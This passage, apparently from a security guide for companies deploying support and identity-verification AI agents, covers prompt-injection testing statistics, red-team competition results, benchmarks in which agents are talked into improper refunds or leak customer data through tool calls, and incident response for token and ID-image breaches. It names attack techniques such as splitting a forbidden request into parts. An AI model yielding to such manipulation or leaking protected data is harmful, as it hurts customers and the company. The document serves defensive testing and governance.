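An agent can pass a long series of tests and still be vulnerable. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to attack it and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 hostile messages would produce about 10 successes.

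Testers can estimate the upper bound by dividing three by the number of clean runs. They need about 3,000 clean runs to bring it down to 0.1%. If one of the original 300 attempts succeeds, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

The calculation requires independent attempts, and testers can easily break that condition by repeating the same attack texts. Thirty texts run ten times each make 300 runs but only 30 different attacks. If none of the 30 ever works, up to about 10% of similar texts might still work. The bound also covers only the kinds of attack in the test, and a real attacker can use another kind.

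Testers should set the number of runs in advance, because a pass means very little if they keep repeating a failed test until it passes.

### Attackers who choose and repeat

An attacker can usually try again after a failure. If each try independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Where customers can open new chats for free, an attacker can make 100 tries in an afternoon.

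Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks broke through 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. They were lower probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others, so repetition helps a lot in some and hardly at all in the rest.

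A low average success rate for attacks doesn't protect a company whose agent faces one of the situations where attacks easily succeed. An average of 1% across 100 scenarios could mean that every scenario fails once in 100 tries, or that one scenario always fails and the other 99 never do. In the second case, an attacker who finds the scenario that always fails will use it every time.

Published results show the same gap between the average and the weakest points. In the 2026 competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, but participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. For all 13 models, successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. Hofer and colleagues' best automated attack on GPT-5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on average, but it worked at least once on 30% of their 80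 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal.

The company should therefore report results for each path on its map, along with the number of attempts before the first success. The redesigned payments agent would have eight results, one for each remaining pair of input and power.

A company that tests its agent with attacks from a cheaper, weaker model could greatly underestimate the risk. In the AgentDojo study, that 4.7% fell to 0.4% when GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks instead of GPT-5.

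Attacks that researchers optimised on a small open model worked on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time. This protects an agent only if attackers can't practise on it directly, but anyone can open a chat with a public support agent.

### Results from customer service

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tests whether customers can talk an agent into refunds or other benefits they aren't due. The benchmark has 100 scripted messages across ten kinds of business. Airline support agents gave in most often, in about 56% of cases, followed by hotel front desks at 28%. Rates for banking, car sales and shopping were between 13% and 17%, while those for second-hand marketplaces and healthcare portals were among the lowest.

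The most effective technique, at 26%, split a forbidden request into parts that each looked harmless. A filter that checks one part at a time would probably miss this, but a refund function that checks the final amount and the customer's eligibility would still block an improper refund, however the customer phrased the request.

After adjusting for the type of business and the judge, Zhang found success rates of 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% for GPT-5, 14.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have superseded all five. Two language models judged the results. Because the agents had no tools and gave only one reply, the benchmark measures how readily an agent agrees to break a policy, not how often a company would have paid.

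*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models kept invented customer profiles confidential. The model had to prepare a product offer, and an untrusted note claimed that the offer tool needed details such as the customer's age and income. Across five versions of DeepSeek and Claude, protected details ended up in the tool call in 20.8% to 75.0% of cases. The overall rate was 66.7% with no explicit restriction in the prompt and 26.7% with the strictest written policy.

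Each version made only 24 calls, one for each combination of policy and pressure, so the study is too small to rank the models. But it shows that testers should check each value in a tool call. A program that only checked whether the agent was allowed to use the offer tool would have passed all of these leaks.

### Competitions and newer models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest competition, in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times in March and April 2025. They succeeded more than 62,000 times across 44 scenarios, which included customer support, finance and healthcare. Attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for attacks hidden in material it read. These rates are per session, so they are higher than 62,000 divided by 1.8 million.

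The organisers then selected attacks that had worked and ran them against 19 models. The models broke their policies in 20% to 60% of scenarios when given one attack per scenario, and most came close to 100% when given ten.

Those models are out of date too, and newer ones resist fixed attacks much better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report the model makers' published figures. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's models and several open ones with an automated attacker that learns from its failures.

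| Model | Test | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Typed directly to the model | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden in content the agent reads | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Learning attacker, 150 attempts | 13% of scenarios | Kurakin and colleagues |
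| Gemini 4 Argon | Learning attacker, up to 320 attempts | 34% of scenarios | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Learning attacker, 150 attempts | 95% to 99% of scenarios | Kurakin and colleagues |

These rows can't be used to rank the models, because each test used different attacks and counted success differently. The Gemini test also ran without Google's defences outside the model. In that test, an attack succeeded if it made the model call a specified tool with the right values. The call had to be unrelated to the user's request, but it didn't have to be harmful. When weaker models wrote the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon withstood up to 150 attempts in 97% to 100% of scenarios. The better models have improved, but a strong attacker with enough attempts can still succeed.

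The Decoder also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, up to about 2.3% of similar ones could still be vulnerable, so the result doesn't show that the problem is solved.

Suppliers don't all publish comparable prompt injection results. After Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May 2026, VentureBeat compared what suppliers had published and found that Anthropic reported results for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google had published no results for Gemini 3. A buyer should ask how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt, and which defences were on.

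### What to test again after a change

Newer models are not always safer. In Zhang's benchmark, GPT-5 gave in more than twice as often as the older GPT-4o. Changing the prompt can also introduce a weakness. If a manager adds a line telling the agent to be generous to long-standing customers, a dishonest customer may get that treatment just by claiming to be one.

Changes to the defences also need a full test. Anthropic measured attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser, with 100 attempts per environment. The success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. The old safeguards barely lowered the rate, which a test of the model alone would not have shown.

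Test results from one channel don't carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. A company that adds phone calls or image uploads to a text-only agent should therefore treat it as a new system.

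The company can match the amount of testing to the change:

- **After any code or permission change:** run the script that replaces the model, and a few dozen ordinary requests.
- **After a new model, prompt, tool or filter:** run the whole set, including every attack that has ever worked.
- **Every week:** run a small fixed sample, in case the supplier has changed something without notice.

The company should also ask its supplier for a fixed model version, so that it can choose when to change. If it tests the old and new versions on the same honest requests, it can see which ones the new version fails. Testing each version on different requests is less informative, because a version that completes 190 of 200 requests could have a true completion rate anywhere from about 91% to 97%.

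Old attacks make a good minimum test, but developers tend to patch the agent against those exact texts. Testers should keep some attacks hidden from the developers and add new ones regularly. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks reused from the Gray Swan competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, but their own attacker still succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in a third of scenarios.

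### Internal tests, outside testers and bug bounties

A company's own staff know how the system is laid out, can read every log and can test after each change, but they share the developers' assumptions. If they all believe that only customers can write to a field, they won't test what happens when a stranger does.

Outside testers don't share that belief and may have seen the same mistake elsewhere. They are expensive and usually have only a few weeks, so the company should give them the map, the tool list and an account on the test copy. Otherwise they waste time working out what a real attacker would have plenty of time to discover. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the competition's results, so a tester's record of finding flaws in agents matters more than the size of the team.

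A bug bounty pays anyone who reports a flaw. It attracts people with unusual ideas and continues after launch, when the hired testers have gone. Inti De Ceukelaire, for example, earned bounties for his reports about chatbot emails. But a bounty can't measure how often attacks succeed, because nobody reports failed attempts. A month without reports may mean that the agent is secure, or that the reward is too small to attract testers.

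If a bounty covers a system that real customers use, its rules should allow researchers to attack only accounts they own and require them to stop as soon as they see someone else's data. A public test copy with fake customers is safer, and lets researchers try attacks that would be unacceptable on the live service. The 2025 competition worked this way, with simulated tools and $171,800 in prizes. The 2026 competition offered $40,000.

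These methods work best in order. Staff should fix what their own tests find before the company pays outsiders, or it will pay them to find faults that a script could have caught. A bounty makes sense once the company has people to read the reports and repair the flaws quickly. Google uses both internal and external programmes, including human testers, to look for new attacks on its Workspace products.

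### Release criteria by severity

A maximum attack success rate is a reasonable release criterion for small, recoverable losses but a poor one for account takeovers. Even if 3,000 test attacks all fail, the true success rate could be 0.1%, and an attacker who sent 10,000 messages could then take over about 10 accounts. For severe actions, the company should require code that blocks the action even when the model does everything the attacker asks.

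The payments company could use these criteria:

| Severity | Examples | Script in place of the model | Attacks on the whole agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Another customer's data, changed contact details, refunds over the limit | Code blocks every forbidden call | Any breach stops the release |
| Moderate | An unrequested refund of up to $100 | Code enforces the limit and the customer's approval | No success in 300 different attacks for each input |
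| Minor | A mislabelled payment, a misleading general answer | No separate criterion | No success in 60 different attacks, or one in about 95 |

The last two rows correspond to upper bounds of about 1% and 5%. They are minimums, because 300 attacks that a model generated from ten ideas are not really independent.

The company also needs a criterion for service, for example that the agent completes at least 95% of ordinary requests and does no worse than the current version. Testers should report security and service results separately, because with a combined score, a very helpful agent could pass despite leaking data.

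Sometimes the model will request a forbidden action and the code will block it. That run passes, but the testers should count the blocked requests. If they are frequent, a single mistake in the code would be enough to cause a breach, and the company may want to add a second check.

When the agent fails a test, developers should resist the temptation to just add a sentence to the prompt and rerun the test. For a severe failure, they should repair the code or remove the tool. For a moderate one, they can lower the refund limit, or switch off refunds when the model has read the input that caused the problem.

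An agent that passes its tests can start by serving 1% of customers, with an employee approving every refund. At the payments company, that would be about 100 messages a day, or 3,000 a month. Nearly all of them would come from honest customers, so the trial would provide good evidence of how well the agent serves customers but very little of how well it resists attacks.

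## Assigning responsibility, supervising suppliers and responding to incidents

An agent that passed every test can still cause harm after launch. A supplier may lose a credential, a developer may add a tool, or an attacker may find a case nobody tested. Someone then has to notice the problem, decide what to switch off, and answer to the customers.

### An inventory with named owners

The company first needs a list of its agents. Each entry should give the supplier, the tools, the credential behind each tool, the records that credential can access, and the employee who owns the agent. The owner should be a named person rather than a team, because someone may need to phone them outside working hours. The owner also needs authority to switch the agent off. Willing notes that an extra login step lengthens the average support call, so a manager judged on call times has a reason to delay a security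 fix.

A company can list its agents more reliably by starting from the service accounts and connected applications in the customer database, ticket system and mail system, and finding out who uses each one, than by asking departments, which will forget some. If nobody claims a credential, the company can suspend it for an hour during the working day and see what stops working.

Each agent needs its own credentials. If three agents use one account, the company can't tell which of them acted, and it can't cut off one without cutting off all three. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST wants every agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it.

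The payments company's list might begin like this.

| Agent | Owner | Credential | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | A named manager in support | New for each case, valid for 15 minutes | One customer's record, refunds up to $100 |
| Passport reader | A named engineer | None | The text of one document |
| Sales chat on the website | Nobody yet | A token with no expiry date, stored by the chat supplier | Every support case |

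The company's engineers built the first two agents and know them well. The marketing team bought the third, and it has the widest access.

### Approval that matches the agent's powers

If a company sends every change to a committee, teams will avoid review by adding tools to agents that are already approved. Approval should therefore be quick for an agent that can do little, and stricter as its permissions grow.

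| What the agent can do | Who approves it | What requires a new approval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer general questions | The owner | Access to any customer's data |
| Read the signed-in customer's record | The owner and a security engineer | A new tool, input or supplier |
| Make small changes that the company can reverse | Also the manager whose budget bears the loss | Also a higher limit |
| Start account recovery or decide an identity check | Also a senior executive and the compliance team | Also a new model version |

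The approvers should see the map of what a message can reach and the results of testing against the release criteria. Changing an agent's access from read to write may take only one checkbox on a settings page, so the system that issues credentials should not issue any with wider access until someone has recorded the approval.

### The theft of Drift's access tokens

The sales chat on the payments company's list resembles Drift, a chat product for company websites. Salesloft, which owns Drift, connected it to customers' other systems with OAuth tokens, which let one program use another on a customer's behalf without a password. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce systems. Google said it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (The Hacker News, 2025).

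Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated the theft. Between March and June, the thieves used Salesloft's GitHub account to download source code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud account and took the tokens for its customers' connections, without needing to manipulate a model. Mandiant dates the intrusion from 22 March, nearly 20 weeks before the first known theft of customer data.

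*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the Salesforce thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves searched the copied data for passwords and access keys that would open other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

Salesloft at first indicated that the campaign did not affect customers without a Salesforce connection. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Some customers also managed their own connections with API keys, which Salesloft could not revoke. A customer who relied on the first announcement could have left a stolen credential active.

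The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed account from a victim. A thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on the evening of 12 August and spent parts of the next few days counting records and learning the system's limits. On 17 August, the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs, but only after Salesforce and Salesloft alerted it on 23 August, 11 days after the first login and three days after the tokens stopped working. It notified the affected customers on 2 September.

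Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. Customers paste such secrets into tickets when they want help, though Cloudflare had never required them to. Cloudflare replaced all 104 tokens and found no suspicious use of them.

### The identity images in Discord's support system

Some users of the chat platform Discord sent it photographs of their government IDs when appealing its decisions about their age. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reports that an intruder compromised its support contractor, 5CA, and that about 70,000 users may have had ID photographs exposed. The intruder wanted a ransom. Discord cut off the contractor's access to its ticket system.

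5CA disputes this account. SecurityWeek quotes the contractor as saying that the incident occurred outside its systems and that it had not handled government IDs for Discord. According to Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked*, 5CA also mentioned possible "human error" without explaining it. An intruder may have used a contractor's account in a ticket system that 5CA did not run. That would partly reconcile the two companies' statements, but it would not explain why they disagree about who handled the IDs.

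The number of images is also in dispute. *Discord Confirms 70,000 Government IDs Exposed in Third-Party Breach* (Dissent, 2025) reposts a report that the attackers claimed to have more than 2.1 million ID photographs. That would be 30 for each of the 70,000 users, too many to be explained by people sending both sides of a card. The attackers had a reason to exaggerate. Discord had a reason to be cautious, but its figure is the better one to use because the company had to notify the people affected.

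Discord also used an age-check supplier, k-ID, for its ordinary checks. Allen (2025), writing in *Discord Security Incident* for the body that certifies k-ID, says that k-ID never stores ID documents and had no part in the incident. The exposed images came from the appeals. A company can therefore have a strict deletion rule for its normal identity check and still accumulate passports in its support tickets, where the difficult cases go.

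### Rules for tokens, images and contracts

Short token lifetimes help less than they seem to. The thief who stole data from Cloudflare exported it in about three and a half minutes, so a token valid for 15 minutes would have lasted long enough. But the export came about four and a half days after the first login. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week. A weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a 65% chance of falling between the login and the export, and a daily one would certainly have fallen between them.

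Replacement fails if the thief is still inside the supplier's systems and can take the new token too. The Drift thieves also stole refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens, so limiting only the access tokens would not have been enough. The company should add restrictions that still work after a theft:

- The token works only from the supplier's published network addresses. Clari/Salesloft says that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known list, so a customer could have refused the rest.
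- The token allows only what the product needs. A sales chat has to create an enquiry, and rarely has to read old support cases or export them in bulk.
- The company can revoke the token itself, without waiting for the supplier.

A standard called DPoP also ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. But if the supplier stores the key beside the token, a thief will take both. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens, which a company can cite when asking a supplier how it stores tokens.

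The longer a company keeps applicants' images, the more of them a thief can take. A company that checks 100,000 applicants a year receives about 274 sets of images a day. A thief could take about 1,900 sets if the company deletes them after seven days, about 8,200 if it deletes them after 30 days, and 300,000 if it keeps them for three years. The company should therefore delete images soon after it has made its decision and the time for appeal has passed, and apply the same rule to tickets, backups and contractors.

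Banks usually can't delete everything, because money-laundering rules in the EU and UK require them to keep identity records for five years after the customer leaves. They can move those records to an archive that no support account or agent can open. A ticket should contain an expiring link to the image, never the image itself.

Some companies can avoid receiving the image at all. Tangermann reports in *Discord's Verification Saga Has Devolved Into a Complete Self-Inflicted Embarrassment* that Discord dropped another supplier, Persona, after a limited test in the UK, because Discord now requires facial age estimation to run entirely on the user's phone. Keeping the image on the phone works for estimating an age, but a bank has to see the document.

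After the theft, Cloudflare wrote software to find secrets in its support cases. A company can run a similar search when a ticket arrives, remove any secrets it finds, and tell the customer to replace them.

**Contracts.** The contract should require the supplier to:

- report a suspected breach within 24 hours, without waiting until it has confirmed the cause
- list every system that holds the company's data or tokens, and whose accounts can open it
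- keep access logs for at least a year, since the Drift intrusion began months before the thefts
- announce new subcontractors in advance
- delete the company's data and tokens when the contract ends

A yearly questionnaire would miss many changes. Clari/Salesloft announced three new subcontractors between February and May 2026, two of them apparently suppliers of chat or agent products. A small company may be unable to negotiate any of these terms with a large supplier, but it can choose a product that lets it restrict and revoke the token, and it can send the supplier less data.

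### Signals to monitor

Some of the most useful signals have a normal value of zero, so nobody has to guess where to set the alarm.

| Signal | Normal level | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reset links sent to a contact that was not on the account | Zero | The address check has failed |
| Records returned that don't belong to the signed-in customer | Zero | A permission is too broad |
| A supplier's token used from an unlisted address | Zero | Somebody has stolen the token |
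| One email address or phone used to recover several accounts | Very low | One person is taking over many accounts |
| Blocked tool calls per case | Low and steady | Somebody is trying variations of an attack |
| Bulk exports and deleted export jobs | Rare and planned | Somebody is copying data |
| Pass rate for each type of identity document | Steady | A new forgery, or a change in the software |
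| Customers who report a change they didn't request | Low | Any of the above, including failures the logs don't show |

A separate program should calculate the first signal from the record of sent messages and the history of each account. If it reused the recovery tool's comparison, a bug in that comparison would also keep the alarm from going off.

Tool calls are worth reviewing even when the code successfully blocks them. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends watching for failed tool calls because they may come from an attacker who is still refining an attack. Cloudflare advises companies to monitor for large exports and logins from unfamiliar locations, but admits that logs of traffic between two suppliers can be hard to obtain.

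### What slow detection costs

The Instagram takeovers show how much early detection could limit the harm. Meta reported 20,225 affected accounts over 44 days, an average of about 460 a day. If Meta had stopped the resets after three days, about 1,380 accounts would have been affected and about 18,800 spared. This estimate assumes an even daily rate, which the filing does not give, and uses a total that Meta calls an upper bound.

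Attacks often grow as word spreads. If the daily number of takeovers had doubled every week and reached the same total, only about 90 accounts would have been taken over in the first three days, and stopping the attack then would have spared about 20,100. Even a late alarm that stopped the attack one week earlier than it was actually stopped would have spared about 10,200 accounts, compared with about 3,200 at an even rate.

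Checking a few cases by hand can catch such a failure if the fraudulent share is large. Suppose a recovery tool sends 5,000 links a day and 460 go to thieves. An employee who checks 50 links at random has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of the 460 that day. If the tool sends 100,000 links a day and 460 still go to thieves, the chance falls to about 21%. A large service therefore needs a program that checks every link.

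### Switching off one tool

A company that can only switch off the whole agent will hesitate to do so, because every customer would lose the service. Each tool should have its own switch, outside the model, that makes the tool refuse all calls. The agent can then keep answering questions while refunds are off.

Meta turned off the faulty recovery tool but kept its other AI support products in service, as Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* notes. Drift's customers faced more disruption because Salesloft took the whole product offline on 5 September 2025 and restored it on 16 September. Their websites had no Drift chat window for those 11 days, and some connections to other products took longer to restore.

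Turning off a tool doesn't undo what it has already started, such as a reset link it has sent or a refund in its 24-hour hold. The off switch should come with a list of these pending actions and a way to cancel them.

The company should test each switch on the live service, perhaps every three months at a quiet hour. It should measure the time from the owner's decision to the last successful call, and confirm that a deputy can operate the switch when the owner is away. It should also revoke a supplier's token during the test, since an unrelated product may turn out to be using the same one.

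When an alarm turns out to be real, the work goes roughly in this order:

1. **Contain it.** Switch off the tool or revoke the token, then cancel pending links, refunds and exports.
2. **Save the evidence.** Copy the logs, the prompts and the model's tool calls before anyone changes the system.
3. **Find everyone affected.** Search for every case that took the same path, including those from before the first complaint.
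4. **Tell people.** Notify regulators, customers and partners within their different deadlines.
5. **Restore carefully.** Add the attack to the test set, fix the check, and confirm that the old route no longer works before turning the tool on.

Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from Salesforce and reconnected each one with new secrets and stricter controls. This was sensible when nobody yet knew how far the theft had spread, but a complete list of connections and what each could access would have made it less disruptive.

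### A human route for affected customers

A customer who has lost access to an account can't use a support channel that requires a login, so the company needs a phone number or web form that works without one. It should be staffed by people who can freeze the account at once and start the same recovery process that the agent uses.

Meta gave its affected users an email address for questions. Discord told users that it would write only from one named email address and would not phone them, which helps people recognise criminals who exploit news of a breach. Discord also told each person whether their ID had been exposed, because somebody whose passport image has leaked needs different advice from somebody who lost only an email address.

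This route also carries risk. In the Discord case, the exposed images came from the system that staff used to handle appeals. Support staff should see an identity document only for the case they are handling, and a contractor's account should not be able to search old documents.

### Whether companies follow these practices

The evidence is thin, and most of it concerns companies after something went wrong. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. About 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those said they lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97% figure is based on fewer than 80 organisations, so it is weak evidence about companies in general. The report also found that 63% of the 600 had no AI governance policy or were still writing one.

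Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes an August 2026 warning from NIST that early deployments put features and immediate value ahead of security. The warning is an informed opinion rather than a measurement of deployments. NIST's February concept paper on agent identity drew more than 600 responses, which shows that organisations are interested in the problem but not that they have solved it.

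There appears to be no public figure for how many companies have a complete inventory or have ever tested a switch for a single tool. Customers and auditors can check a company by asking to see the date and result of its last test.

### What current guidance asks for

Four sets of guidance are useful to a company that deploys a support or verification agent. They overlap a good deal but start from different problems.

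| Guidance | Starting point | Most useful advice | What a company must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's ten tenets | Who the agent is and what it may do | A separate identity for each agent, with minimal access that the company can revoke | Checks on documents and customers |
| The NCSC's article on prompt injection | A model can't reliably separate instructions from data | Limit the damage, and avoid the technology where the remaining risk is too high | Controls on suppliers and account recovery |
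| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Who is accountable | Decide limits and human checkpoints before launch | Detailed settings for each tool |
| OWASP's list for agentic applications | Which attacks to expect | A checklist of ten risks for designers and testers | Owners, deadlines and customer remedies |

NIST began an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). In October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) set out the ten tenets. According to Biometric Update, they also require access decisions that don't depend on the model's judgement, and a record of actions that the agent can't alter. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and acknowledges that standards don't yet fully meet every tenet. Following a US executive order,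 NIST now calls AI "super intelligence", so searches of its website may need that term.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and give users the information they need to act responsibly. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The first item on the list is attacks that redirect an agent's goal, and others include misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, and compromised suppliers.

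The guidance differs most on human approval. Singapore's framework relies on checkpoints where a person approves significant actions, though it warns that reviewers may trust the system too much. NIST's August post lists overusing approvals as a poor practice, along with shared credentials and tokens that never expire. *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a summary in the Japanese trade publication @IT, describes an alternative that NIST mentions, in which a person approves a "flight plan" in advance and software stops the agent if it leaves that plan. A company can follow both sets of advice by reserving approvals for rare and serious actions.

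NIST and Willing both point out that customers are starting to use their own agents, a problem few support teams have prepared for. If a customer gives an agent their password, the company can't tell whether the customer or the agent ordered a payment. Willing adds that security questions fail against software with perfect recall, and that fraud filters may block an honest customer's agent. Until good standards exist, the company should give such an agent a separate, limited permission that the customer can withdraw, and require the customer to make any sensitive change in person.

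No single document covers all the incidents described so far. A company that followed only the NCSC's article on prompt injection would still have been exposed to the Drift theft and to a broken address check. OWASP's list would have led the company to ask about both, but it doesn't assign responsibility for answering those questions.

Guidance on responding to AI agent incidents is aimed mainly at developers, not at businesses that buy agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents escape their controls during training or evaluation. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that these practices leave victims exposed. Parnes has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells incident response, but the gap is real for a business that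 only buys an agent. Such a business can still use the five phases (preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting) and the advice to confirm that an incident is contained before agents resume work.

All of this guidance is voluntary. The law firm Pillsbury expects NIST's work on agents to influence purchasing requirements and supplier reviews, and possibly what regulators expect, so a company may first encounter the guidance as a requirement in a customer's contract.

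### Legal duties in late 2026

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. In 2022, the chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which Air Canada's policy did not allow. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information and that the correct policy was on another page of its website. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

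The Moffatt ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is ordinary. A company is responsible for its website, and a customer has no reason to know that one part of it is wrong. Moffatt won because he reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. A customer who tricked an AI agent into promising a refund would have a much weaker claim, but the company would need a stored copy of the conversation to prove the trick.

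**Automated decisions.** Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a bank account will often qualify. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the result.

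A decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if an employee simply approves whatever the software recommends. The reviewer needs the authority and the information to change the decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning might apply to an identity supplier's score, though the case did not concern one. Face matching uses biometric data, which the law protects more strictly, so a decision based on a face match will usually need explicit consent or a specific legal basis. The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept tighter limits for sensitive data, including biometric data.

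Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, including regular testing. It doesn't mention agents, but a regulator could reasonably ask why an agent that sets ticket priorities had write access to every customer's record.

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, as with stolen passport images, Article 34 requires the company to tell the people affected as well. A supplier that processes data for the company must report a breach to it without undue delay. European regulators generally treat the company as aware once the supplier has told it, so a supplier's delay may not count against the 72 hours, but it leaves customers unprotected for longer. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the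 deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify the regulator only of high-risk breaches. A company should plan for 72 hours unless that change has taken effect.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems leaves out biometric verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as comparing a selfie with the applicant's own passport. Searching for the same face among all existing customers is a different use, and a company should take advice before assuming that the exception covers it. The list includes software that assesses a person's creditworthiness, except when it detects financial fraud, so an agent that checks a passport and then scores a loan application can be on the list for the scoring alone. The duties for listed systems don't apply until December 2027. Since August 2026, suppliers have had to design systems that talk to people so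 that users know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

A bank can pay a supplier to check identities but remains responsible for the result. The UK's money-laundering regulations allow outsourcing only if the firm stays liable for any failure. US bank regulators said much the same in joint guidance in 2023. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and include certain terms in contracts. Firms must also report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If a contract gives a supplier three days to report a breach, the firm would be poorly informed when it has to file its own report.

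From July 2027, a new EU regulation on money laundering will also prohibit firms from outsourcing the decision to accept a customer. A supplier's agent may then collect the documents and run the checks, but the bank will have to make that decision itself.
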